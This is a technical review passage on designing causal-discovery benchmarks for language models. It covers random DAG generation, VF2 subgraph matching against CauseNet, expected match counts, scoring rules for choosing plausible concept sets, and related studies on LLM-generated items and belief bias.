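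The 5-point and 15-point scale-free graphs therefore have one density each instead of two, and the benchmark has about 630 links, not the nominal 666. If the arrows kept their original direction, these graphs also contain no forks, because each point has at most one effect. Anyone reusing the generator should count the links in its output before describing the densities.

Keeping the number of links per point roughly constant also makes the small graphs much denser than the large ones. A solver with no causal knowledge could put the concepts in a random order and draw an arrow for every pair. Its expected F1 would be 0.41 on a graph with 5 points and 7 links, but 0.17 on one with 15 points and 22 links. A model can therefore score lower on larger graphs simply because guessing works less well there. With only one graph per combination, a difference between two combinations may also come from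 which graphs the program happened to draw.

### Building in the reasoning to be tested

A designer can start from small motifs such as the fork, the chain and the collider instead of leaving the patterns to chance. In a chain, a solver has to distinguish an indirect effect from a direct one. In a fork, it must not mistake two effects of one cause for cause and effect, and in a collider it must not infer a link between two independent causes. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) builds larger graphs by joining several motifs at shared points.

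*Project Auto-World* (2026), a study of puzzles about family relationships, argues against purely random graphs because the conditions that make reasoning hard seldom arise in them. It also notes that a designer who instead builds in known difficulties may miss others, because nobody knows in advance everything that a given model will find hard.

*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately constructs logic problems that ask a model to find every valid proof of a conclusion. Each problem needs a complete list of proofs, which the program gets by working backwards. It starts with the conclusion as a bare symbol, Q, and picks a basic form of argument that would establish it. If it picks modus ponens, the rule that "P" and "if P, then Q" together give Q, it adds those two statements as premises. It then looks for premises that would establish P, and continues until the chain reaches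 a chosen depth.

To create a second proof, the program returns to a conclusion partway along the chain and builds another set of premises for it. The program gives each new premise a new symbol unless it is deliberately reusing one. An accidental reuse could connect two branches and create a proof that is missing from the answer key.

After this, a language model replaces the symbols with a story. In one example, Emma can enter a vault with a PIN, a fingerprint or a security escort. An automatic theorem prover, Prover9, then checks that each step follows and that the premises lead to the conclusion and do not contradict one another. The program discards any item that fails. The finished set has 900 items, with 2 to 19 proofs each and an average depth of about six.

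The CauseNet protocol cannot rely on fresh symbols, because real concepts already have links to other concepts. Its rule against extra links among the chosen concepts serves a similar purpose, but covers only links that CauseNet records. The protocol could still use the backward construction, since the matching step accepts any DAG. A designer could start with an effect that must arise by two separate routes, build backwards to the causes, and then search for concepts that fit.

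### How many structures there are

A random structure can add novelty only if there are many structures to draw from. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) has the counts. Its *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes* lists 29,281 for five points and 4,175,098,976,430,598,143, or about 4.2 × 10^18, for ten. MathWorld's *Acyclic Digraph* gives the formula behind them, where a(n) is the number of labelled DAGs on n points, a(0) is 1, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of n:

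a(n) = sum over k from 1 to n of (−1)^(k−1) × C(n, k) × 2^(k(n−k)) × a(n−k)

Each term chooses k points as root causes. An arrow may or may not run from each of them to each of the other n−k points, which gives the power of two, and the other points can form any DAG among themselves. The alternating signs correct for counting a graph with several root causes more than once. For five points, the smaller counts 1, 3, 25 and 543 give

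a(5) = 43,440 − 16,000 + 1,920 − 80 + 1 = 29,281.

Most of these graphs differ only in their labels, which are just placeholders until grounding. For example, "X1 causes X2" and "X2 causes X1" are different labelled graphs with the same shape. *Number of acyclic digraphs with n unlabeled nodes* (Sloane) lists 302 shapes with five nodes and 1,165,948,612,902 with ten.

Fixing the number of links reduces the choice further. Of the 302 shapes on five points, Howroyd (2021) counts 60 with five links and 63 with seven. The lower-triangle method can produce only shapes in which a single root cause affects every other point. An OEIS table, *Triangle read by rows*, counts nine of these with four links, 25 with five and 46 with seven. Reversing the arrows in the four-link shapes gives the nine shapes that the five-point scale-free graphs can take. Altogether, the five-point part of the benchmark can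 contain at most 9 + 60 + 63 = 132 shapes, few enough to fit in one training set.

The novelty of small items must therefore come from the names. Li and Russo report thousands or millions of matches for a single DAG, far more than the 132 shapes. The 29,281 labelled graphs add no further variety, because once the program has chosen five concepts, CauseNet determines every arrow among them.

Larger graphs come in more shapes. According to another OEIS table, there are 298,250 connected shapes with ten points and ten links, so a batch of a few dozen would probably contain no repeats. This protects against a model that has stored whole graphs, but not against one that recalls each link separately. Even a model that processes three concepts at a time will encounter only six shapes, however large the graph.

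### Why a large count proves little

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger, quantitative claim. Its programs generate problems for 44 tasks, from adding up lists to solving Sudoku. Each program takes a set of parameters and a random seed, a number that determines its random choices. The paper reports more than 10^15 possible combinations for every task and assumes that a training set holds fewer than 10^12 items. Dividing the second number by the first gives a chance below one in a thousand that a new problem matches an item in the training data.

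This argument covers only the memorisation of exact problems, as BeyondBench acknowledges. Even there it has a gap, because it counts combinations of parameters and seeds, and two combinations can produce the same problem. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, BeyondBench uses 3 to 12 disks and labels the pegs with letters. There are 15,600 ways to label the pegs with three different letters and 797,148 legal arrangements of the disks, which makes about 12 billion starting positions. If the goal can vary as freely as the start, the total is about 5 × 10^15, but the paper gives more than 10^18. For two other tasks, it gives a minimum of only 10^12 problems, and dividing by that number yields no protection.

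A correct count would still include many copies of the same problem. Relabelling the pegs does not change the moves that solve the puzzle. Swapping the digits of a Sudoku consistently gives 362,880 versions of one grid, all solved by the same steps. BeyondBench treats such relabelled copies as a safeguard, and they do prevent a model from reciting a stored answer word for word. But they resemble the semantic duplicates that raised scores in the MuSR experiment, where the models had also never seen the exact test items.

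Problems can also differ in content but require the same method. There are more than 10^26 lists of eight whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, and one method of addition handles all of them. BeyondBench regards learning such a method as genuine learning, which is reasonable for a test of addition. In a causal test, however, a model may learn a pattern in the generator's graphs, such as the single root cause in every lower-triangle graph. It could then use that pattern to rule out arrows without knowing anything about the concepts.

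The designer therefore has to try two sets of items on a solver to find out whether they differ in a way that matters. *Project Auto-World* did this with a small neural network and puzzles of at most eight people. After training on puzzles from one motif-based sampler, the network solved 96% of new puzzles from that sampler but only 19% to 58% of those from four others, although the rules of kinship were the same. Li and Russo's three samplers allow a similar comparison if the designer draws many graphs from each and keeps the size, the actual number of links and the selection rule the same.

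## Finding real concepts that fit the structure

A random structure becomes a test item only when a program finds concepts in the knowledge base with the same pattern of links. Sparse structures have many matches, but dense ones match only a few heavily linked parts of the knowledge base. The density of a structure therefore affects which subjects a benchmark covers, even before anyone judges whether the concepts belong together. Some designers avoid the search by sampling facts directly from a knowledge base or by asking a language model to name the points in the structure, but both methods change the basis for the answer key.

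### What counts as a match

Under Li and Russo's rule, each point gets a different concept, and the concepts have links exactly where the structure has arrows. Mathematicians call such a match an induced subgraph isomorphism. In symbols, let the structure H have points V_H and arrows E_H, and let the knowledge base G have concepts V_G and links E_G. A match is a one-to-one function f from V_H to V_G such that, for any two points u and v,

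(u, v) ∈ E_H if and only if (f(u), f(v)) ∈ E_G.

A structure might have arrows from A to B and C, and from both B and C to D. If the knowledge base links heavy rain, flood, landslide and road closure in this pattern but also contains "heavy rain → road closure", the induced rule rejects these four concepts. A looser rule, which requires a link for every arrow but allows extra links, would accept them. The answer key would then mark "heavy rain → road closure" as an error, although the knowledge base lists it as a fact.

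The looser rule would also select the most heavily linked concepts more often. Under that rule, four concepts with all six links that a DAG on four points allows would match every four-point DAG. If they were used for a chain of three arrows, the answer key would mark as absent three links that are in the knowledge base.

Descriptions of VF2, the search algorithm Li and Russo use, differ on which rule it follows. *Deep Analysis on Subgraph Isomorphism* (2020) describes VF2 as following the induced rule, while *Edge-wise Graph Alignments* (2026) presents the looser search as the basic form and the induced search as a variant that also keeps track of missing links. A designer who uses VF2 from a software library should check which version the library implements.

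The induced rule also keeps feedback loops out of the benchmark, however common they are in the knowledge base. If the base contains both "stress → insomnia" and "insomnia → stress", no match can include both concepts, because a DAG cannot contain a loop. Longer loops are excluded for the same reason.

### How VF2 searches

Trying every ordered choice of five concepts from the high-precision version of CauseNet would take about 3 × 10^24 attempts. VF2 instead builds a match one point at a time and abandons it as soon as something does not fit. Suppose a small base contains these links:

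- heavy rain → flood
- heavy rain → landslide
- flood → crop loss
- flood → road closure
- landslide → road closure

A search for the four-point structure above could go like this:

1. The program tries "heavy rain" for A.
2. It tries "flood" for B. The base has a link from heavy rain to flood and none in the other direction, so the partial match is consistent.
3. It tries "crop loss" for D. Flood has a link to crop loss, and heavy rain has none, as the structure requires.
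4. C must now be an effect of heavy rain and a cause of crop loss. The only candidate, "landslide", has no link to crop loss, so the program backtracks to step 3.
5. It tries "road closure" for D. "Landslide" now fits C, and the match is complete.

VF2 can often avoid dead ends like the one in step 4. According to *Survey on Instruction Selection* (2013), VF2 has two rules that check the arrows into and out of each new point, and three look-ahead rules that check whether enough candidates remain for the points still to come. Here, D needs a second cause and crop loss has none left, so a look-ahead rule would reject crop loss immediately.

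If the search continues, it finds the same four concepts again, with flood and landslide swapped between B and C. This counts as a second match even though the causal graph is the same, so there can be more matches than different graphs.

*Isomorphisms between dense random graphs* (2023) notes that finding induced matches is NP-hard, so no known algorithm stays fast in every case as the graphs grow. House of Graphs, an online database, uses VF2 to find graphs that contain a given pattern, and *Knowledge management in House of Graphs* (2026) warns that this can take prohibitively long. *Efficient Implementation of Color Coding Algorithm for Subgraph Isomorphism Problem* (2019) tested a different algorithm on patterns of 10 points in random graphs of 150 points. Some searches hit the ten-minute limit, and the hard cases were mostly dense graphs.

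CauseNet has far more than 150 points, but it is very sparse. In the high-precision version, a concept has about 2.5 effects and 2.5 causes on average. Once VF2 has matched one point to a concept, it can usually choose the next from a few neighbouring concepts instead of all 80,000. The structures are also small, with at most 15 points.

If the search fails or takes too long, the designer can draw another structure, but should record how often this happens. Discarding structures without a match biases the final set towards patterns that are common in the knowledge base, so the set is less random than the structures originally drawn.

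### How many matches to expect

A rough estimate shows which structures are likely to have matches. Suppose that someone kept the 80,223 concepts and 197,806 links of the high-precision CauseNet but placed the links at random. The chance of a link from one given concept to another would be

p = 197,806 / (80,223 × 80,222) ≈ 0.000031,

or about one in 32,500. A structure with n points and m arrows needs links in m particular places and none in the other n(n−1) − m. With N concepts to choose from, the expected number of matches, counting swaps like the one above separately, is

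N(N−1)…(N−n+1) × p^m × (1−p)^(n(n−1)−m) ≈ N^n × p^m.

The approximation works because links are so rare that the third factor is almost 1. For 5 points and 5 arrows, the expected number of matches is about 91. Each additional arrow divides this number by 32,500, so a structure with 5 points and 7 arrows has an expected 9 × 10^-8 matches, or roughly one match in every ten million such graphs.

| Points | One arrow fewer than points | As many arrows as points | Li and Russo's denser setting |
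|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 million | 91 | 9 × 10^-8 (7 arrows) |
| 10 | 270 million | 8,300 | 2 × 10^-19 (15 arrows) |
| 15 | 25 billion | 760,000 | 2 × 10^-26 (22 arrows) |

For sparse structures, these numbers are compatible with the thousands or millions of matches that Li and Russo report. The estimate fails for dense structures, since their benchmark includes graphs with 15 points and 22 arrows. The gap is wider if they used the full version of CauseNet, which has less than one link per concept. The expected number of matches for 5 points and 7 arrows then falls to about 5 × 10^-15.

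The estimate fails because some concepts in CauseNet are hubs, with far more links than the rest. If "stress" had 1,000 effects, it could serve as the cause in up to 999,000 forks, counting each pair of effects in both orders. The whole randomly linked graph would have only about 490,000 forks in total. Hubs help more at some points of a structure than at others, and *Variational principle for scale-free network motifs* (2019) works out which points of small patterns tend to fall on hubs.

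Hubs are probably not the whole explanation. *Subgraphs in random networks* describes real networks that contain certain patterns much more often than randomised versions in which every point keeps its number of links. In a causal knowledge base, one likely reason is that concepts from the same field form clusters. For example, a cluster of 100 medical concepts with links in 10% of the possible places would have 990 links, only 0.5% of those in the high-precision CauseNet. If those links were placed at random within the cluster, the expected number of matches for a structure with 5 points and 7 arrows would be about 230. For a cluster of 200 concepts with the same density, the expected number of matches for a structure with 15 points and 22 arrows would be nearly 5,000.

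### How dense structures narrow the benchmark

A match for 15 points and 22 arrows has links in about 10% of the possible places, compared with 0.003% in CauseNet as a whole. Few parts of the graph are likely to be that dense, and those parts probably cover subjects that many web pages discuss in causal terms, such as common diseases. Asking for denser structures therefore narrows the range of subjects to ones that language models have probably read a lot about.

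Dense structures also tend to be matched with vague concepts. Li and Russo give "illness" and "problem" as examples of hubs that are too general, and one of their rules for choosing among matches penalises such concepts. It is hard to say whether a "problem" directly causes anything, so we learn little when a model disagrees with the answer key about one.

Separate searches are also likely to find the same concepts. Eighteen graphs in Li and Russo's benchmark have 15 points each, which makes 270 points to fill. If all the matches came from a cluster of 200 concepts, each concept would appear 1.35 times on average, and some links would probably recur as well. The graphs would then be less independent of one another, and a model that knew one field well could do well on many of them. To prevent this, a designer can count how often each concept and link appears, and remove concepts from the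 knowledge base once a graph has used them.

Keeping the first match, as Li and Russo do for a third of their graphs as a baseline, adds another bias. Which match comes first depends on how the software orders the concepts, and *Edge-wise Graph Alignments* mentions that modern versions of VF2 use the number of links to guide that order. If the order is the same every time, similar structures are likely to get similar concepts.

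Collecting the first thousand matches and choosing the best may not help much, because VF2 changes the most recently named point first, so consecutive matches often differ in only one concept. Shuffling the concepts before each search works better. Every concept that can lead to a match then has an equal chance of being assigned to the first point the program names, however many matches it leads to. This makes hubs less likely to appear at that point than if the designer drew at random from the full list of matches.

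### Sampling from the knowledge base

A designer can avoid the search by taking some linked concepts from the knowledge base and using whatever structure they form. Researchers have often tested matching algorithms in a similar way. *Isomorphisms between random graphs* (2021) calls these "easy cases", because a pattern taken from a graph is certain to occur in it. This certainty is a weakness when testing an algorithm but helps when building a benchmark.

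In return, the designer gives up control over the structure. The program has to follow links from one concept to the next, because if it chose concepts at random, only about one in 1,600 sets of five would contain any link, assuming CauseNet's links were evenly spread. Following links leads it to hubs, which are concepts with many links, and the structures it finds will be those common in the knowledge base. For a causal graph, this method also leaves the problem of missing links unsolved.

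Sampling works better for questions about a few facts. Zhang and colleagues' KGQAGen, for example, collects facts around a topic in Wikidata. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) presents a program that generates questions which describe something without naming it and ask for a calculation about it. For the Chilean city of Los Ángeles, the program first looks up the population and area and computes the population density. A language model then extracts facts about the city from chains of up to two links in Wikidata. The program requires at least three facts from three different chains, and checks each fact against its chain and the corresponding Wikipedia article. Finally, the model combines the facts into a question.

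The program rejects a question if rerunning the calculation gives a different answer, if the text reveals the name or the answer, or if the description is ambiguous. It also removes questions that the model can already solve, and near-duplicates. Of the 354 questions that remained, human reviewers accepted 268, or 76%. The other 86 had these faults:

| Fault | Questions |
|---|---|
| Outdated or incorrect source data | 30 |
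| Description that fits more than one thing | 24 |
| Claim invented by the language model | 19 |
| Wrong thing identified | 9 |
| Property attached to the wrong link in a chain | 4 |

Outdated data mainly affected the financial questions, whose source figures change every quarter. Without the 30 data errors, 84% of the questions would have been valid. The model introduced some of the other faults when it put correct data into words. For example, Wikidata records that certain compounds were found in an organism, but the model wrote that the organism produced them. In another case, Wikidata places the Nufenen Pass in the Lepontine Alps, which border the Uri Alps, but the question stated that the pass itself borders the Uri Alps.

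The 76% depends heavily on one person's judgement. Two annotators checked each of 159 questions and agreed on 76% of them, but annotators often agree by chance when most questions are valid. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.30. The first author therefore reviewed all annotations and made the final decisions.

DRBENCHER relies on Wikidata for the truth of its answers. As with KGQAGen, missing facts do less damage than in a causal graph, but they can still make a description ambiguous. If Wikidata does not record that a second city also fits, no query will detect that the question has two answers.

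### Letting a language model name the points

The third route keeps the random structure and asks a language model for concepts that fit it. The model is not limited to the contents of any particular knowledge base, so it can fill even a dense structure with specific concepts from a chosen subject. However, it is difficult to ensure that these concepts have the required causal relations.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) developed *iTAG* to produce paragraphs for testing programs that extract causal graphs from text. It starts with a random DAG of 3 to 10 points, and a language model proposes a concept from business, medicine or law for each point. A different model then judges five times, for every ordered pair, whether the first concept directly causes the second, based on whether the second would change if the first were absent. The program reports an error if an arrow gets fewer than three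 yes votes, or if a pair without an arrow gets three or more. The first model then revises as few concepts as it can, and the check starts again, for up to ten rounds. No errors remained in 99.1% of cases.

The first model then writes a paragraph that conveys the arrows without stating them mechanically. Eleven trained annotators read each paragraph and drew the causal graph it described, without seeing the original graph. The F1 between their majority graph and the original was 0.986 for graphs with 3 points and 0.951 for those with 10. At 10 points, the majority graph had on average 0.98 extra arrows and 0.71 missing ones.

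The repeated checking accounts for much of this accuracy. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, as the generator and compared iTAG with a simpler method that accepts the first set of names. The simpler method scored 0.77 for 3 points and 0.54 for 10, while iTAG scored 0.98 and 0.92.

These figures measure whether a paragraph conveys the intended graph, not whether the graph is true of the world, because the annotators were told to mark only causal relations that the text supports. One of the paper's examples uses study, talent, knowledge, skill and success. Its paragraph connects talent to skill but not to knowledge, although talented people may well learn more from the same amount of study. An annotator who follows the text would leave out the arrow from talent to knowledge, and so would the answer key. This is acceptable for a test of reading, since the paragraph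 largely stipulates the answer.

If a designer removed the paragraph and gave a model only the names, the same answer key would be much weaker, because it would rest on the checking model's opinion. A tested model could then score well by sharing that opinion, whether or not it was correct. Wang and colleagues use different models for proposing and checking to make the process less circular, but models trained on similar text may have similar misconceptions. The researchers also treat a missing arrow as soft evidence, because a short text can rarely rule out a direct effect. Names that two language models readily agree on are likely to describe familiar causal relations, which a third model has probably memorised too.

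Xu and Fu (2026), in *NoisyCausal*, protect the answer key by putting the relevant numbers in the question. They start with random graphs of 3 to 7 points and give each point a real-world meaning, such as infection, taking medicine or recovery. The paper's main text attributes these names to a curated vocabulary, while its appendix prints a prompt that asks a language model to assign them. Each graph then gets probabilities, from which the answer follows. In one example, 10% of people have an infection and 70% of those take medicine. Within three days, 90% of people who take it recover, as do 40% of those who do not. The share of people still infected is then

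0.10 × (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.025.

The answer is true by stipulation, so a badly chosen name can make the story odd without making the answer wrong. The benchmark has 10,617 questions, and Xu and Fu report no human check of the names.

Unclear wording can still make a stipulated answer key unreliable. Elsewhere in the paper, the same example appears with the question "What is the infection rate?" and the answer 0.025. Most readers would answer 10%, the figure the item gives for infections. Xu and Fu's method answered 85.0% of a sample of 1,000 questions correctly when the prompt included the correct causal graph. Without a human review of the items, nobody can tell how much of the remaining 15% comes from faulty reasoning and how much from faulty questions.

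The variable names also affect performance on these questions, even though the answers follow from the numbers. When Xu and Fu shuffled the names across the graph, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 63.4%. Part of that drop probably happened because the graph in the prompt no longer matched the story, so the drop does not measure only how much the model relied on its medical knowledge.

For a test of real causal knowledge from names alone, CauseNet remains a better basis for the answer key than a language model's opinion, because a reviewer can trace each link to a source. iTAG's check could help find links that CauseNet lacks. Li and Russo's 54 graphs contain 5,760 ordered pairs, so five votes on each would take 28,800 short judgements, which a program can collect cheaply. A human reviewer would then examine only the pairs where most votes contradict the key. The votes themselves should not change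 any answers, or models would score higher for agreeing with the one that voted.

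## Choosing the most plausible match

A search can return thousands of matches for one structure, and the designer has to pick one. The choice matters because the names provide almost all the information in the test. "Flood" and "road closure" are more informative than X1 and X2, but names help only if a reader can tell what they refer to and imagine them in one situation. In a graph that puts "depression" beside both "unemployment" and "strong winds", the word could mean an illness, an economic slump or a weather system.

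### Three selection rules

Li and Russo used three rules for choosing a match, each for 18 of their 54 graphs. The first, a baseline, keeps the first match the search finds. The second chooses the match whose concepts have the lowest total degree. A concept's degree is the number of causes and effects it is linked to in the whole of CauseNet, so this rule favours niche concepts over hubs such as "illness". The third, the semantic rule, chooses the match with the lowest weighted sum of three penalties.

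Two of the costs use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a word or phrase, in such a way that phrases with related meanings get similar lists. Each list defines a direction in space. The cosine distance between two embeddings is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. For a match with concepts S, whose average embedding (the centroid) is μ, the costs are:

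- H_compact = mean of d_cos(emb(v), μ) over all v in S
- H_spec = mean of log(deg(v) + 1) over all v in S
- H_corr = 1 − Spearman(d_graph, d_sem)

H = w1 × H_compact + w2 × H_spec + w3 × H_corr

The compactness cost is low when the concepts share a theme, as virus, fever and fatigue do. The specificity cost penalises hubs. For the correlation cost, the program compares the number of links on the shortest path between each pair of concepts with the pair's cosine distance. Spearman's correlation is 1 if the two measures rank the pairs identically and −1 if the rankings are opposite, so this cost is low when concepts that are close in the graph are also close in meaning.

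The formulas don't specify whether a shortest path may run against the arrows or what distance to use when no path exists, so anyone who reimplements the score has to decide both. Some pairs of nodes have no path between them whenever the Erdős–Rényi method generates a disconnected graph.

### Scoring two candidates by hand

Take a chain of four points, A → B → C → D, and two invented matches for it:

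- heavy rain → flood → road closure → delivery delay
- moths → holes → sprained ankles → missed rehearsals

Every link in the second chain is believable, but moths make holes in jumpers and people sprain their ankles in holes in the ground. Suppose the two matches have these invented properties:

| | Rain chain | Moth chain |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of A, B, C, D | 199, 599, 39, 9 | 19, 29, 9, 1 |
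| Cosine distances AB, BC, CD | 0.25, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.75, 0.80, 0.70 |
| Cosine distances AC, BD | 0.45, 0.50 | 0.95, 0.90 |
| Cosine distance AD | 0.60 | 0.85 |

If all embeddings have length 1, the compactness cost of four concepts is 1 − √(4 + 2s)/4, where s is the sum of the six pairwise cosine similarities (each is one minus the distance). The rain chain has an s of 3.55 and a cost of 0.17, while the moth chain has an s of 1.05 and a cost of 0.38.

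With natural logarithms, the specificity cost of the rain chain is

(log 200 + log 600 + log 40 + log 10) / 4 = 4.42,

and the same calculation gives 2.35 for the moth chain.

For the correlation cost, the graph distances of the six pairs are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Tied values share their average rank, so the ranks are 2, 2, 2, 4.5, 4.5 and 6. For the same pairs in the same order, the rain chain's semantic distances have ranks 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 and 6, which gives a correlation of 0.93 and a cost of 0.07. The moth chain's have ranks 2, 3, 1, 6, 5 and 4, which gives a correlation of 0.74 and a cost of 0.26.

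| Cost | Rain chain | Moth chain |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Specificity | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Correlation | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Total with equal weights | 4.66 | 2.99 |
| Total with specificity rescaled | 0.72 | 0.90 |

With equal weights, the moth chain wins easily, although it is worse on both costs that measure coherence. The specificity cost outweighs them because its range is much wider. The compactness cost lies between 0 and 1 for embeddings of equal length, and the correlation cost between 0 and 2, but the specificity cost has no fixed upper limit. It is 1.8 if every concept in a match has five links, about the average in the high-precision CauseNet, and 6.9 if every concept has 1,000. That difference of 5.1 is more than the other two costs could offset together. Base-10 logarithms would narrow it, but the moth chain would still win by 1.66 to 2.16.

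If the best-connected concept in the knowledge base had 9,999 links, dividing the specificity cost by log 10,000 ≈ 9.21 would put it on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rain chain would win, as the last row of the table shows. Lowering the specificity weight below about 0.19 would also make the rain chain win. Either change is easy in Li and Russo's software, which lets users change the weights or supply their own scoring function. The problem is milder for dense structures, whose matches tend to lie in the same heavily linked parts of CauseNet and so have more similar degrees.

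Without rescaling, the semantic rule largely duplicates the degree rule, but the two can disagree. For example, suppose one set has one concept with 1,000 links and three with two links each, while another has four concepts with 250 links each. The total degrees are 1,006 and 1,000, so the degree rule narrowly chooses the second set. The semantic rule chooses the first, with a specificity cost of 2.6 against 5.5, because the logarithm shrinks the effect of a single large hub. It can therefore choose a set with one very vague concept if the others are obscure enough.

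### Where closeness in meaning misleads

Even after rescaling, the correlation cost penalises a common and sensible pattern, in which one cause has several similar effects. For example, heavy rain may cause a flood and a landslide, each of which closes a road. In this four-point structure, the flood and the landslide are two links apart, but their embeddings are probably closer than those of any linked pair because both are natural disasters. If they are the closest pair in meaning, and heavy rain and road closure are the most distant, the correlation is 0 and the cost is 1. A match with unrelated disasters in place of the flood and the landslide could have a cost as low as 0.17.

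The compactness cost favours matches that contain synonyms. CauseNet keeps "rain" and "rainfall" as separate concepts, so a match that contains both will look very compact. The answer key would then treat the two as distinct variables, and a question about whether one causes the other has no sensible answer. Requiring a minimum distance between any two concepts in a match would prevent this.

Cosine distance also cannot distinguish a cause from its effect, because the distance between "flood" and "road closure" is the same in both directions. Embedding whole statements instead of single concepts would barely help. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) embedded causal relations from ConceptNet and CauseNet along with their reversed versions, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.97 between the two. A low semantic score therefore means that the concepts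 belong to the same subject, but the arrows between them may still not make sense.

### Plausibility against novelty

As the five-concept rain example showed, concepts that belong together are easier to connect from memory and more likely to have causal relations that the knowledge base lacks. The compactness cost favours such concepts, so a match with a low score may produce an easier test with a worse answer key. This is an inference from the method's design, not an experimental result.

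The specificity cost favours niche concepts, which models are less likely to have memorised because fewer web pages discuss them. But a concept may have only three links because few pages mention it, so the answer key may omit some of its real causes and effects. Choosing a compact cluster makes the match more plausible, but it risks both a less reliable answer key and a less novel test.

Some evidence supports the part of this argument about memory. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* counted how often causal relations occurred in the training data of models including OLMo-7b-Instruct and BLOOM-7b1. Accuracy and F1 both correlated strongly and positively with that frequency. The finding is about single relations, so it does not establish that compact matches contain more of the frequent ones. A designer could check this by counting how often each linked pair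 appears together in a searchable corpus.

A more direct test would compare models' scores under the three selection rules. Li and Russo break down their results by graph size and type but not by selection rule. Anyone could make the comparison with their published graphs, though 18 graphs per rule would be enough to detect only large differences. When their language model received only the names, the F1 of the arrows it listed as required had a standard deviation of about 0.21 on the CauseNet graphs. If the spread is similar under each rule, the averages for two rules would have to differ by about 0.13 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With equal weights, the degree and semantic rules may also have chosen similar concepts, so finding no difference between them would be weak evidence about coherence.

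### How familiar content sways answers

Experiments on reading and logic show more directly how much a model's answers can depend on whether the content is familiar. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) turned chains of causes from CauseNet into short stories. They had a language model write a sentence for each link in some stories, and used sentences that CauseNet had collected from the web for the others. They then asked a model whether, according to the story, one event caused another.

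To find out where a story conflicted with the model's expectations, they also asked the model whether a causal effect between the two events would be atypical. One chain led from streambank erosion to higher prices, for example, which the model considered atypical. Roughly 5% of the relations in CauseNet conflicted with its expectations. The researchers collected 100 stories that contained such a conflict and 100 that did not, with these results:

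| Sentences | How the model answered | Accuracy without conflict | Accuracy with conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | directly | 99.8% | 67.2% |
| Written by a model | after step-by-step reasoning | 99.6% | 73.1% |
| Written by a model | by extracting the causal graph | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| From the web | directly | 90.9% | 52.1% |
| From the web | after step-by-step reasoning | 89.2% | 57.6% |
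| From the web | by extracting the causal graph | 97.9% | 93.2% |

In the graph condition, the model wrote out all the causal links in the story, and the researchers read the answer from its graph. The high accuracy in this condition makes it unlikely that the conflicting stories were just unclear. The model could find the links, but when asked directly about a pair, it often answered from its expectations.

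The same thing happened with invented stories. In one, a stressful job led to a lack of sleep, which increased happiness and then improved cognitive function. GPT-4o did poorly on direct questions about stories of this kind, but much better when the researchers took the answers from its graph. Stories that mentioned effects before causes also lowered its accuracy, so Yamin and colleagues told all the conflicting stories in causal order to keep the two problems separate.

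A test like Li and Russo's gives the model no story, so the model must rely almost entirely on its expectations. Choosing more typical links would therefore raise its score without any change in the model. If 5% of links are atypical, a graph with 22 links contains about one such link. The other 21 are not necessarily easy, because a model may accept a link as typical when asked about it but still fail to propose it unprompted.

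Psychologists use the term belief bias for the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured it with 1,280 syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. If all canines were cats and all canines were dogs, for example, it would follow that some dogs are cats. The argument is valid, but the conclusion is false. Their measure, the content effect, is the average of two differences in accuracy:

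- on valid arguments, accuracy with true conclusions minus accuracy with false ones;
- on invalid arguments, accuracy with false conclusions minus accuracy with true ones.

A content effect of 0 means believability made no difference on average, and 1 means it fully determined the answers. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61% of those with a false one. On invalid arguments, it scored 98% when the conclusion was false and 68% when it was true. Its content effect was 0.348, which step-by-step reasoning reduced to 0.096. For Qwen3-14B, which was trained to reason at length, the effect fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

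Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activity for arguments it judged valid and subtracted the average for those it judged invalid, which gave a direction representing validity. They found a direction for plausibility the same way, using statements the model judged true or false. The two directions were similar, with average cosine similarities of 0.53 to 0.64, and adding the plausibility direction to the model's activity could change its judgement of validity. Models whose two directions were more alike tended to have larger content effects.

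Teams in SemEval-2026 Task 11, a research competition, tried to reduce the effect. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reduced it substantially by replacing the content of each syllogism with its abstract structure. This works because a syllogism states everything needed to judge it. In causal discovery from names, the same step would remove the names, which are the only evidence. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found a high content effect in the small model Qwen 3 4B, but warned that the competition's ranking metric is so sensitive on small samples that it can penalise accurate systems with little bias.

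These results suggest that belief bias is real but depends heavily on the model and on how it answers. Step-by-step reasoning almost eliminated it on syllogisms but helped much less with the CauseNet stories. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the reason for this difference is unclear. The percentages also may not hold for newer models. More reasoning may not help much on a test based only on names, because there are no premises to reason from.

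### Automatic scores, human ratings and model ratings

Li and Russo report no human ratings of how plausible their graphs are, so we do not know whether people find scenarios with lower semantic scores more believable. The human checks in related work, including the annotators' work on iTAG, measure whether a text conveys its graph, which it can do even if the graph is absurd. In Yamin and colleagues' study, some of the authors reconstructed causal chains from 100 of the invented stories without seeing the original graphs, and found the correct order 98% of the time.

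A small study would fill the gap. Several people could rate 100 matches by how easily they can picture one situation that contains all the concepts. The designer could then correlate the average ratings with each of the three costs. With 100 matches, each correlation would be accurate to within about 0.2, enough to show whether each cost's weight is justified.

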